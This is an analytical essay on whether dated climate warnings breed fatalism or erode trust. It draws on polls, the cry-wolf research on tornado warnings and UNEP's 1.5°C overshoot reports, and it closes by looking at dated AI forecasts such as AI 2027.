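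Critics' best evidence comes from the spring of 2022. The IPCC reported on 4 April that emissions had to peak by 2025, and the next survey began nine days later. *Climate Change in the American Mind, April 2022* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and Rosenthal, 2022) found that 17% agreed it was too late, the highest share in the series. That was five points higher than in November 2019, a bigger difference than chance would usually produce, but the two surveys were two and a half years and a pandemic apart. When Kenny and Geese later asked people in four countries, few could pick out the 2025 date.

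If the report did cause the rise, the effect faded. *Climate Change in the American Mind*, by Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2023), put the share at 14% in December 2022. In March 2023 the IPCC published another major report, and the *Guardian* told readers to "act now or it's too late". A month later only 13% of Americans thought it was too late, according to the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's *5. Fatalism* (2023). Its *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2024) put the figure at 12% the following spring. So the share was unusually high after only one of the three IPCC reports.

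The slight rise in fatalism to 16% in May 2025 doesn't fit the critics' explanation well, because Americans were hearing less about global warming by then. Only 37% said they heard about it in the media at least once a month, compared with 56% in November 2019. But the media question covers all climate news, not just deadlines, and people who read about a deadline in 2019 may still have remembered it in 2025.

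Other signs of discouragement have grown more clearly. In September 2021, 39% of Americans agreed that one person's actions make no difference to global warming, according to the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's *5. Efficacy Beliefs* (2021). The share was 47% in spring 2024 and 44% in May 2025. The share of people who tell Ipsos that they personally have a duty to act has also fallen since 2021. The share of Americans who feel hopeless rose from 34% in May 2025 to 40% in November, according to the Yale program's *Climate Change in the American Mind* for that autumn. The researchers haven't repeated the "too late" question often enough to tell whether fatalism is now rising too.

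### Canadians overestimate the number of doomers

In July 2025 the Canadian environmentalist David Suzuki told the news site iPolitics that the fight against climate change was lost. A few weeks later, Ross's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* reported on a survey of 1,431 Canadians. It found that 11 to 12% were doomers, people who believe that climate action no longer matters. But on average, Canadians guessed that 42% of their compatriots were doomers.

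A mistake of 30 points could itself do harm, because cutting emissions depends on other people joining in. Someone who thinks four in ten of their neighbours have given up has less reason to start. Americans make a similar mistake about worry. The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication found that in November 2025, 64% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about global warming, and 61% of Americans underestimated how many others were.

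About 18% of Canadians recalled Suzuki's "too late" headline. He was well placed to persuade people, since 79% knew his name and the public broadly trusted him on the environment. Of those who had seen the headline, 54% discussed it with others, most often with frustration, helplessness and anxiety.

However, many people who recalled the headline didn't accept Suzuki's conclusion that it's too late. At least a third of them were not doomers. That minimum assumes that every doomer in Canada recalled the headline, so the true share is probably much higher. Ross had no survey from before the interview, so nobody can tell whether Suzuki created any new doomers. The survey does suggest that a warning can make people feel helpless without convincing them that it's too late.

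Doomers were more common among heavy users of social media. Up to 37% of Bluesky users described themselves as doomers, but this figure is uncertain because the network is fairly small and a survey of this size probably included few of its users. Reading gloomy posts may turn people into doomers, or doomers may spend more time reading them. Either way, Canadians who see a lot of these posts could easily overestimate how common the view is.

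Campaign advisers are more worried than these numbers seem to justify. Climate Access' *What do Canadians really think about climate change?* says growing segments of the public think it is "probably too late". In Re.Climate's *Unpacking Canadians' Contradictory Beliefs About Climate Change, Pipelines and Renewables*, researchers attribute doomism to a lack of good information and people's sense that they are alone in their concern, and say people adopt it and disengage to cope. If that's right, telling Canadians how few of them have given up might do more good than removing dates from warnings. But the survey Ross describes would need to follow the same people over time to show that they felt alone before they gave up.

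### Doomism in public debate

*Doomism* means publicly arguing that it is too late to act on climate change. It could spread among writers and campaigners without showing up much in polls. In *Framing the climate crisis*, Merry and Mattingly looked for it in news stories and environmental groups' statements about IPCC reports from 2013 to 2022. They suspected that people had begun to redefine a problem they once thought solvable as beyond human control.

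Merry and Mattingly used software to analyse the text and found only limited changes in tone and content. They interpret this as a political system under-reacting to increasingly dire news. The finding also counts against the idea that the 2018 deadline made mainstream debate fatalistic. However, environmental groups have a reason to avoid fatalism, because a charity that tells donors it is too late will struggle to raise money. Doomism could have grown on social media while newspapers and charities kept their usual tone.

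Michael Mann, the climate scientist who defended the science behind the 2030 date, has become doomism's best-known critic. In *The New Climate War* (2021), he wrote that it had arguably become a bigger threat to climate action than denial. People who think nothing can help end up doing as little as people who think there is no problem. Mann also accused people with an interest in fossil fuels of encouraging despair to protect their business.

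The accusation about motives is hard to apply to the best-known doomers. An oil company might benefit from Suzuki's despair, but he spent decades campaigning for the environment. Mann's stronger argument, from physics, is that warming should more or less stop once people stop adding carbon dioxide to the air, so every tonne they avoid emitting limits the damage. On that evidence, the fatalistic claim is false however many deadlines governments miss.

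Some doomers make a different claim, that it is too late to prevent a disaster and people should prepare for one. Jem Bendell, then a professor of sustainability at the University of Cumbria, argued in *Deep Adaptation* (July 2018) that climate change would soon cause societies to collapse. He thought admitting this would help people decide what to protect and what to give up. He can't have got the idea from the "12 years" headlines, because the IPCC report that prompted them came out three months after his paper.

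The novelist Jonathan Franzen made a milder case in the *New Yorker* in September 2019. He thought the world would miss its climate targets and that pretending otherwise distracted people from things they could still save. Critics called him a doomer, but he still thought it worth cutting emissions, which makes him a pessimist by the definitions used here. Suzuki also urged communities to prepare to look after themselves in emergencies.

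They are right that communities need to prepare whether or not emissions fall. But people can prepare without giving up on limiting warming. A town that builds flood defences still benefits if the sea rises less. Bendell's argument works only if collapse is inevitable, and the IPCC's findings don't support that conclusion, because they describe harms that grow with temperature.

### Do deadlines explain who is fatalistic?

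If deadlines spread fatalism, it should be most common where people have heard the most about them. The Ipsos results tentatively suggest the opposite. India had by far the highest share agreeing that it was too late, at 62%, followed by Thailand at 37% and Malaysia at 35%. Japan was the only other country besides India where more people agreed (33%) than disagreed (24%).

Britain and Canada had the lowest share of people who agreed that it is too late, at 17%. Britain is where the *Guardian* ran its "12 years" headline and Extinction Rebellion blocked London's roads. The average across the survey's six mainly English-speaking countries was 20%. In Sweden, where Thunberg began the school strikes, 20% agreed and 59% disagreed, the highest level of disagreement in any country surveyed.

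Countries differ in many ways besides how often their newspapers mention deadlines, so this is only weak evidence. People in some countries may agree more readily with any statement a pollster shows them, which could inflate the Indian figure. Indians may also have had more experience of dangerous heat and floods. Ipsos didn't ask people whether they had heard a climate deadline. A better test would ask this and then compare, within each country, people of the same age and politics who had and hadn't heard one.

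The evidence about individuals doesn't support the critics much either. Kohl and Stenhouse's deadline article strengthened readers' belief that action would help. YouGov's May 2025 poll contains a small hint in the critics' favour, because Democrats, who probably heard more about deadlines, were a little more likely than Republicans to say it was too late to avoid the worst effects (13% to 8%). But the poll included only about 400 Democrats and 330 Republicans, so the gap could be chance, and 65% of Democrats thought the world could still avoid the worst effects with a drastic change.

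### Why have Democrats become more pessimistic?

Pessimism has risen much more clearly than fatalism. In 2022, 51% of Democrats thought countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change, and 46% thought they would. By 2026, 69% were pessimistic. Kennedy and Pula found that Democrats drove the overall rise in American pessimism.

The lack of progress on emissions could explain some of this. In 2018, cutting the world's emissions roughly in half by 2030 would have taken cuts of about 5.6% a year. The world didn't make those cuts, and by 2026 halving emissions in the four years left would take cuts of about 16% a year. People who follow emissions have good reason to be less hopeful than they were in 2018.

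A deadline can add to this pessimism even if nobody finds it frightening, because it gives people a standard for judging progress. Somebody who sees new solar farms might conclude that things are going fairly well, unless they also know about the 2030 milestone and can see that the world is nowhere near the required cut. This hurts campaigns if discouraged supporters leave, but those supporters are right about the shortfall, and hiding the target would be a poor way to keep them hopeful.

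American politics explains the timing better. Kennedy and Pula point out that pessimism grew while the Trump administration was leaving international climate agreements and weakening limits on power plants. The share of Democrats who thought the government was doing too little about climate change also rose, from 80% under President Biden to 87% in 2026, close to its level in Trump's first term.

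Even so, two surveys four years apart can't separate the effects of the election from those of rising temperatures or an approaching deadline. If Democrats become more hopeful under the next Democratic president while emissions stay high, politics was probably the main cause. If they stay just as pessimistic, the missed milestone will look more important.

### Do fatalists do less?

Mann's case against doomism depends on fatalists doing less than they otherwise would. Marlon and colleagues tested how doubt relates to action in *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (2019), using surveys of Americans. People who doubted that humans would do enough tended to support climate policies more and be readier for political action, while fatalists, who thought humans couldn't change the outcome, tended to be less supportive and less ready to act.

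People who were hopeful because they saw others acting were more engaged, while those who hoped that God or nature would fix the problem were less engaged. This supports the distinction between pessimism and fatalism, and suggests that campaigners needn't worry much about supporters who expect governments to fail but still think success is possible.

But the surveys are correlational, so they can't show that fatalism made anybody stop acting. Someone who never wanted to give up flying may decide afterwards that it is too late for that to help. Their fatalism would then be an excuse for inaction, and persuading them that there is still time might only lead them to find another.

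Research on emotions in Britain has the same problem. Psychologists asked 418 people how strongly they were feeling ten emotions, such as fear, dread, hope and helplessness. They also measured support for nine climate policies and gave participants a dull task, ticking certain numbers on a page. The researchers would have a tree planted for each page of 60 numbers a participant finished, up to eight pages. This measures effort better than asking people what they intend to do, though it is very different from joining a protest.

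Among people whose other emotions were similar, those who felt more fear supported climate policies more, and those who felt more dread supported them less. The researchers suggest that dread might be a more intense fear that makes people defensive, much as in Witte's model. But neither emotion predicted how many pages people finished. Helplessness, the emotion closest to fatalism, predicted neither policy support nor effort.

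The result for dread is weak grounds for advising campaigners against deadlines. Together, the ten emotions and gender explained only about 5% of the differences in policy support. The researchers tested 30 links between an emotion and an outcome, and chance alone would produce one or two that looked real. Fear and dread also usually go together, so the analysis relies on people who feel a lot of one and little of the other, who may be unusual. Participants rated their general feelings at the end of the study, so some of the dread may have had nothing to do with the climate.

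## What happened to public trust when deadlines passed?

Dozens of climate deadlines have already passed, so researchers can start testing the cry-wolf argument before 2031. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 were wrong, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021).

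The 11 predictions made before 2000 looked 22 years ahead on average, and the 68 made later looked 21 years ahead. Carnegie Mellon concluded that the apocalypse is "always about 20 years out", but that describes the average, and many of the warnings were shorter. Even if all 11 early predictions had expired by the end of 2020, at least 37 of the later ones must have expired too. This means more than half of the later predictions allowed about 20 years or less, and the others must have looked further ahead.

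If every new speaker picks a date about a generation away, the average stays the same even if nobody revises an earlier prediction, so a steady average doesn't show that the same people kept postponing the end. Politicians offered many dates. In 2006, for example, Al Gore gave the world ten years and Tony Blair gave it ten to fifteen.

Rode and Fischbeck's list is not a fair sample of climate science. They compiled it by searching the internet for statements by "various public figures" (*List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions*, 2019), which favours claims extreme enough to get attention, including from people who collect failed predictions. Ordinary forecasts have done better. Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature from 1970 onwards in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (2020). Ten were consistent with the warming that followed,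 and 14 were consistent after the researchers allowed for differences between expected and actual emissions.

Rode also pointed out that people can only observe a truly apocalyptic forecast failing, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Any list of past forecasts of this kind will therefore have a failure rate of 100%, however good the forecasters were.

Rode and Fischbeck found that scientists acknowledged uncertainty in 81% of their predictions, while other speakers did so in less than half of theirs. Predictions that gave a date without hedging also turned up more often in web searches. Rode and Fischbeck suspect that the media prefer certainty, but fame could explain part of the pattern, since a well-known speaker such as a prince gets coverage whatever he says.

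A bigger problem is that they count at least some action deadlines as failed forecasts. They cite the then Prince Charles, who warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people did not act, and say he has been wrong so far. But if no collapse has occurred soon after a missed action deadline, that doesn't prove the warning wrong, because the harm may still come. Critics can fairly reply that people risk very little by giving a warning nobody can check for decades.

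### Three years to safeguard the climate

In June 2017 Christiana Figueres, the UN's former climate chief, and five co-authors published "Three years to safeguard our climate" in *Nature*. They argued in the accepted manuscript, *We have three years to stabilize the climate, let's go*, that the Paris temperature goals would become "virtually unattainable" if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level. This was a deadline for action, and they did not say that anything would happen to the climate in 2020.

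They based it on a remaining carbon budget of between 150 and 1,050 Gt for the Paris goals, with emissions at 41 Gt a year. The middle of that range, 600 Gt, would last nearly 15 years at a constant rate, but the world would then have to stop emitting almost overnight. If emissions had instead begun falling in a straight line in 2020, the 600 Gt would have allowed about 23 years to reach zero, compared with only 13 if the decline began in 2025. RealClimate published a graph making the same comparison, with emissions peaking in 2016, 2020 or 2025.

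Journalists made the date sound more final. AFP's headline was *2020 deadline to avert climate catastrophe* (2017). World Economic Forum's *These experts say we have three years to save the planet* (2017) said the worst effects of climate change would "take hold" in about three years, which turned a deadline for action into a prediction of when those effects would begin. Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, one of the six authors, also used dramatic language. In Potsdam Institute's *Turning the Climate Tide by 2020* (2017), he said that negligence before 2020 might leave the world "fatally wounded".

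*A Short History Of Climate Alarm*, from Net Zero Watch, a British group that campaigns against net-zero policies, includes Figueres's deadline in its list of those that have expired. It jokes that she gave the world three more years of "breathing space", which then ran out. The three years did pass, but the joke works only if readers think a disaster should have followed.

The action failed. Emissions dipped during the pandemic and then recovered. The authors had also set targets for 2020, which they admitted might be "visionary at best, unrealistic at worst". They wanted renewables to supply 30% of the world's electricity and electric vehicles to make up 15% of new car sales. The world met both targets in 2023, according to figures from the think tank Ember for electricity and the International Energy Agency for cars. That was about three years late, but closer than the authors seem to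 have expected.

Their main claim has held up for 1.5°C, which the UN now says the world will exceed. It is too early to judge the claim for the other Paris goal, keeping warming well below 2°C. The Potsdam Institute wrote that staying below 2°C would be "almost infeasible" if action came after 2020. UN researchers still have a pathway that would keep warming below 2°C, but governments are nowhere near following it.

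### A hundred months

The New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, began the 100-month countdown on 1 August 2008. *One Hundred Months* (2008) said that when the countdown ended, greenhouse gas concentrations would begin to exceed a point at which averting potentially irreversible climate change was no longer "likely". The deadline therefore marked a change in the odds of success, which people would not be able to see directly.

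The campaign's slogan was "We have 100 months to save our climate". Halfway through, 50 politicians, campaigners and think-tank staff signed an open letter in the *Guardian*. Carbon Brief's *Can we estimate the tipping point into irreversible climate change?* (2012) reports that they said another 50 months of emissions would be enough to push the Earth past a critical threshold into uncontrollable climate change. The signatories presented this as certain, whereas the campaign had earlier given only odds.

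The countdown ended on 1 December 2016. The following week, Hulme wrote that keeping warming below 2°C was no less likely than it had been before the deadline. He added that scientists couldn't identify the date of such a threshold even if one existed.

Prince Charles gave his own version of the deadline in a speech in Rio de Janeiro in March 2009, *Less Than 100 Months to Act*. He said that people had less than 100 months to change their behaviour "before we risk catastrophic climate change". MercoPress left out the word "risk" in its headline, *Prince Charles tells Brazilian hosts a hundred months to save the planet* (2009). Two months later he told a business summit in London that 98 months were left, and he also invoked a ticking doomsday clock. He was counting from the Rio speech, so his deadline fell in July 2017. The think tank's clock had only about 91 months left when he spoke in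 London.

Net Zero Watch awards Charles the prize for "getting it wrong most often". Taken literally, his Rio warning said the risk of catastrophe would begin if people hadn't changed by mid-2017. They hadn't, and the risk is real, so the lack of a catastrophe in 2017 doesn't refute him. His record is weaker when his warnings are taken together. According to Hulme, by 2016 he had moved the deadline for avoiding catastrophic climate change to 2050. Anyone who heard both dates could reasonably conclude that mid-2017 had not been the last chance. If he had explained what had changed, they might have seen the new date as a correction.

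### Thunberg's deleted tweet

In 2023, opponents of climate policy claimed that Greta Thunberg had predicted the end of the world for that year. FactCheck.org's *Viral Posts Distort Greta Thunberg Tweet Warning About Climate Change* (2023) traced the claim back through a series of retellings, each worded differently, to a lecture by James Anderson, a Harvard professor of atmospheric chemistry.

| When | Who | The claim |
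|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Anderson, as reported by *Forbes* | People must stop carbon pollution, and remove it from the air, within five years to keep any permanent Arctic ice |
| February 2018 | The news website Grit Post | Humans will go extinct unless they fix climate change by 2023 |
| 21 June 2018 | Thunberg, quoting Grit Post's article | A top climate scientist warns that climate change will wipe out humanity unless people stop using fossil fuels within five years |
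| 21 June 2023 | Donald Trump Jr. | Thunberg predicted that the end of the world would begin today |

Thunberg repeated a deadline for action, and her critics treated the date as a forecast. But she also spread a false claim. Anderson said the line about wiping out humanity was a "complete fabrication", and Thunberg later deleted the tweet.

The headline of Young (2023), *Greta Thunberg deletes 2018 tweet saying world will end in 2023*, added that she did so after the world did not end. Some readers pointed out that even if the tweet had predicted this, she still had three months to go. Trump's post got more than 99,000 likes. Full Fact's *Greta Thunberg didn’t predict the world would end in June 2023* quotes the Conservative MP Craig Mackinlay, who called Thunberg's tweet "another doomsday prediction" that had proved wrong.

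The critics who celebrated Thunberg's mistake mostly ignored a better example of a missed forecast, which came from Anderson, a scientist in the relevant field. He told FactCheck.org his point had been that, at the 2018 rate of loss, the Arctic would have no floating ice within five years. There was still ice in 2023. He said the last 15 to 20% had survived because Greenland's ice protected it.

In each of these cases, listeners could easily have thought that someone had promised a disaster by the date. A correction protects a misquoted scientist only if those listeners see it.

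### The 1.5°C limit

The 2030 deadline has effectively expired early. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an annual Emissions Gap Report, which compares governments' plans with the cuts needed to meet the Paris goals. In October 2026 UNEP concluded that the world could no longer limit warming to 1.6°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The emissions cut of about 45% by 2030 in the IPCC's 2018 summary came from pathways that stayed within that limit.

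Warming has not yet reached the 1.5°C limit. Geo News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the world has warmed by roughly 1.4°C, based on the multi-decade averages UNEP uses. But UNEP expects warming to pass 1.5°C within a few years.

The Indian Express' *Breach of 1.5 degree Celsius temperature threshold now ‘unavoidable’* described this report and another UNEP report from September as the first authoritative reports to accept that the breach was inevitable. UNEP had come close to accepting this in November 2025, when its lead author, Anne Olhoff, said the world could "no longer totally avoid" overshoot, according to Dawn's *World will overshoot 1.5°C climate goal, UN says*. In 2026 UNEP also gave up on keeping the overshoot very small.

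UNEP now wants governments to keep the overshoot short and return to 1.5°C by 2100. In its best pathway, warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century. The table compares how far total greenhouse gas emissions must fall below 2025 levels on that pathway with how far they would fall if governments fully carried out their latest pledges.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
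| UNEP's lowest-overshoot pathway | 18% | 45% | 69% |
| Governments' pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% | No figure given |

Even this pathway has only about a 50% chance of getting back to 1.5°C by 2100. It also relies on removing about 320 Gt of carbon dioxide from the air, equal to about eight years of emissions, and UNEP is not sure that can be done. If UNEP's new dates become slogans, it will be easy to leave out the 50% chance.

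Hulme and his co-authors predicted in 2019 that politicians would let the temperature overshoot and then count the deadline from when it came back down. That is close to what has happened. There is still a good reason to have a target after missing one, because each extra five years of emissions at the current rate adds around 0.1°C to the peak, though critics can call this moving the goalposts. UNEP has also been open about changing the task. It calls 1.5°C the "central benchmark" but says the challenge has shifted "from avoiding overshoot to navigating it" (Argus Media, *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in ‘next few years’*, 2026).

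The headlines were blunter. The Irish Times ran *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026), and Scientific American ran *U.N. admits exceeding the 1.5-degree-Celsius global warming target is ‘unavoidable’*. The full headline of Common Dreams' *'We Must Pull Out All the Stops'* (2026) called the target "dead", but the person it quoted, UNEP's director, went on to say that returning to 1.5°C was possible. UNEP had called its October report *The Point of Return*, but *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026), in The Brussels Times, suggested that it was "rather a point of no return".

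António Guterres said, "Overshoot is not surrender." He was right, but in 2019 he had described 1.5°C as the threshold of irreversible climate disruption. Someone who believed him then might now feel either despair or relief that the threshold was less definite than he had suggested. Scientists who always described risk as rising gradually have less to explain.

Climate Analytics, one of the two organisations behind the Climate Action Tracker, which rates governments' climate plans, worried that UNEP's September report could encourage despair. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), it accepted that the breach was inevitable but objected that the report described the problem without properly analysing the solutions and included little about phasing out fossil fuels.

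The Climate Clock dropped below three years in July 2026, so it still shows time left to prevent 1.5C of warming, which UNEP considers unavoidable. Both can be right, because the clock only divides the remaining carbon budget by current emissions, whereas UNEP also considers how fast emissions could fall. In September UNEP identified only one pathway within that budget, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Has Missed 1.5C Warming Target, UN Declares*. It has carbon dioxide emissions falling steadily from 2025 to zero by 2031, which nobody expects. People who pass the clock in Union Square see only that almost three years are left.

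### The scenario that critics called a failed prediction

In 2026 climate sceptics got another argument that scientists had raised a false alarm, this time over a scenario with no deadline. The scenario, RCP8.5, was one of four that researchers developed in 2011 for climate model experiments. It assumed very high emissions, which would warm the world by nearly 5°C. On 17 May, President Trump celebrated the scenario's retirement by writing "GOOD RIDDANCE" and claiming that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong, as quoted in Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*.

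ScenarioMIP, the group of scientists who design scenarios for climate models, made the decision, not the UN committee. Van Vuuren and colleagues (2026) set out the change in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, a paper in *Geoscientific Model Development*, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*. The IPCC will draw on the new scenarios in its next report, expected in 2028 or 2029.

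Van Vuuren and colleagues called emissions that high implausible because renewables had become cheaper, governments had adopted climate policies, and recent emissions had followed a lower path. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, quotes these reasons accurately in *RCP8.5* but argues that the scenario had supported a false story of crisis and misinformed costly regulations.

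Researchers and reporters often called the RCP8.5 emissions scenario "business as usual", which made it sound like a forecast, although nobody designed it as one. Hausfather and Peters criticised this in *Nature* in 2020. Readers who had seen years of alarming stories based on the scenario had some reason to feel misled, though more by the label than by the modelling.

Some of the drop in projected warming is due to progress in policy and technology. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* puts the expected warming without that progress at about 3.5°C, the average of a range of scenarios. Policy and technology have since cut that by about 0.7°C. Using RCP8.5 as the starting point would make the cut look like 1.7°C. The other 1°C was never likely to happen, so it is neither a failed forecast nor a success for climate policy.

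The new scenarios do not discredit the old warnings. The highest could still lead to more than 4°C of warming by 2100, according to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, and preliminary estimates show none staying below 1.5°C. Trump's post mentioned only the worst case, but Van Vuuren said in Harvey (2026), *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*, that the loss of the best case left the world "in a much worse situation" than 15 years ago.

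### Did trust in climate scientists fall?

Americans' trust in scientists fell after 2020, but expired climate deadlines are not the obvious cause. In January 2019, three months after the "12 years" headlines, 86% of Americans told the Pew Research Center they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest. The share was 87% in April 2020, fell to 73% in October 2023 and recovered slightly to 76% a year later.

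Most of the fall was among Republicans, whose confidence dropped from 85% in April 2020 to 61% in 2023, then rose to 66% in 2024. Among Democrats it stayed close to 90%. The timing suggests that the pandemic was the cause, because scientists became involved in fights over lockdowns, masks and vaccines. Democrats were probably more likely to have believed the climate deadlines, so missed deadlines should have reduced their trust more.

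But Pew asked about all scientists, so its results could hide a small loss of trust in climate scientists. *Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* (Ghasemi et al., 2025) used a survey of almost 70,000 people in 68 countries. People trusted climate scientists slightly less than scientists in general, and people on the right tended to trust climate scientists less. This fits the idea that politics shapes trust, but a single survey can't show whether anyone's trust has fallen, let alone whether a missed date caused it.

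The people who mocked Thunberg's tweet mostly show that opponents can use an expired date. Trump's son and a Conservative MP critical of net zero had little trust in her to lose. In the earlier worked example of failed warnings, one failure lowers a listener's confidence that a source is reliable from 80% to 60% if she starts out trusting it, but only from 10% to 4% if she starts out doubtful. The doubtful listener has hardly changed her mind, but she can now cite the failure to her friends. A poll taken after the deadline would group her with people who lost trust because of the mistake, since both would distrust the source and cite the mistake.

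Her friends may matter more. If they had trusted climate scientists, the story could reduce their trust even though the date had passed unnoticed. This cry-wolf effect would depend on opponents spreading the story, and it would probably be stronger where the parties disagree about climate policy. We can't tell from likes on a post how often this happens.

The Climategate scandal is a rough comparison for a missed deadline. In November 2009 somebody published emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and opponents said they exposed a fraud. Inquiries found no evidence of one. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz et al., 2013) found that Americans' trust in scientists as a source of information on global warming had fallen significantly, mainly among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views. So people who are already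 inclined to be suspicious can still lose trust, and a sceptic's argument may influence people who weren't already convinced by it. However, an accusation of fraud is much more damaging than a wrong date, and the affair received far more coverage than any expired climate deadline.

To separate the two groups, researchers would need to ask the same people about their trust before and after a deadline, and whether they had heard the original warning. Surveys about the breach of 1.5°C could do this over the next few years. For now, the best evidence on failed warnings comes from weather forecasts.

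### Do people ignore tornado warnings after false alarms?

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. After accounting for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths.

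That is a large effect, and it was measured in deaths rather than survey answers. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people ignored the warnings, and places with many false alarms might also be more dangerous in ways their data missed.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) came to a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people said they would take shelter. People's perceptions of the rate did not match the actual rate, and they generally believed warnings were more accurate than they are. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they would protect themselves.

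This is hard to reconcile with the idea that false alarms cause deaths by making people complacent. If residents don't know how often the warnings are wrong, it is hard to see why they would discount them. However, people may tell a researcher that they would take shelter and then not do it. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger et al., 2015) also surveyed people in tornado-prone areas and found that their views of warning accuracy did partly reflect the local record. Those who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would act.

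LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015) tested false alarms in an experiment, where they could be assigned at random. Participants received a temperature forecast and advice, then decided whether to pay to salt a town's roads before a cold night. They did this repeatedly, and leaving the roads untreated cost them much more than salting if it froze. Participants followed the advice less when it had produced more false alarms, but the effect was modest, and slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no reliable difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing improved their decisions more.

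The experiment shows that a cry-wolf effect can occur when people see each failure and bear the consequences. LeClerc and Joslyn's participants learned by the next round whether the advice had been right, and it always came from the same source. Climate deadlines take years to expire and come from many people, and listeners often disagree about what the warning meant. Most people also seem to forget the dates. These differences should make the effect weaker for climate change, unless somebody keeps reminding people of the dates.

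### Does admitting uncertainty protect the speaker?

LeClerc and Joslyn's result suggests that scientists could protect their credibility by giving the odds. Howe and colleagues (2019) tested a similar idea in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* by showing a nationally representative sample of Americans a forecast of sea level rise from global warming. Some also saw the worst case, and others saw both the best and worst cases.

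Giving people both ends of the range increased their trust in the scientists and their acceptance of the forecast, but giving only the worst case did not. Most of the climate deadlines gave only the worst case. For example, the IPCC estimated in 2018 that warming would likely reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, but the slogan mentioned only 2030.

Admitting more uncertainty did not always help. When Howe and colleagues added that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify, the gain in trust disappeared. A scientist who gives a range of years for a climate threshold may be trusted more for being honest, then lose that trust by adding that nobody knows how society will respond. But this caveat is often true, and leaving it out would set people up for another disappointment.

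In a series of experiments, Juanchich and colleagues (2025) compared "unlikely" with phrases that express the same odds, such as "there is a small probability". Readers thought that scientists agreed less and had weaker evidence when an outcome was described as "unlikely". "There is a small probability" is therefore a safer phrase for a scientist warning about a remote but disastrous outcome. But in one of the experiments, 90% of participants already thought global warming was probably happening, so the advice may not work on people who distrust climate scientists.

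Neither team tested what happens after a forecast fails. Giving a range should help then too, because someone who had heard the IPCC's full range would not be surprised by an uneventful 2031.

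## Which warnings about AI carry dates, and what has become of them?

In April 2025 a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a story in which companies build AI systems far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In January 2026 newspapers reported that the group had postponed its predictions, and in November 2026 the group returned a central one to 2027. A fair judgement of the forecasters requires checking what they predicted and how likely they said it was, because the headlines alone could suggest that they were making it up as they went along.

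### Forecasts, deadlines and company targets

*AI 2027* gives forecast dates. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. In its story, AI systems take over a company's programming, then its research, and then design ever better versions of themselves, which is called an intelligence explosion. The story ends in superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. Many other forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do such work at least as well as people.

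Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told Congress in September 2026 that perhaps a year remained to act. Like the climate deadlines, his was a deadline for action, so the absence of a disaster by September 2027 wouldn't prove him wrong.

OpenAI has a *company target*, a date by which a company plans to have built something. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had an internal goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might fail completely, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*. Altman meant this as a plan, but people who fear an intelligence explosion will hear it as a warning. A company can also affect whether its target is met, by spending more or by loosening its definition of a researcher.

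In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The six months ended in September 2023 without a pause. Google had announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and no government stepped in. The letter didn't say when any harm would come, so the passing of the date shows that the campaigners failed to persuade the companies but isn't evidence about whether the systems were dangerous.

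In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. The group called this plan *AI 2040*. Somebody who saw only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could mistake the new target for a forecast that had slipped by 13 years.

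Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, said in *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (August 2025) that "we're two years away from something we could lose control over". He framed his forecast as time left, and the two years run out in August 2027. In the same article, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares said that time had already run out to put adequate technical safeguards in place. The article called this a sort of fatalism, but Soares was still raising the alarm, which makes sense only if he thinks somebody can respond to it.

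### What the authors expected in April 2025

People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because of Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 he wrote a similar story about the years up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said could pass for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the period.

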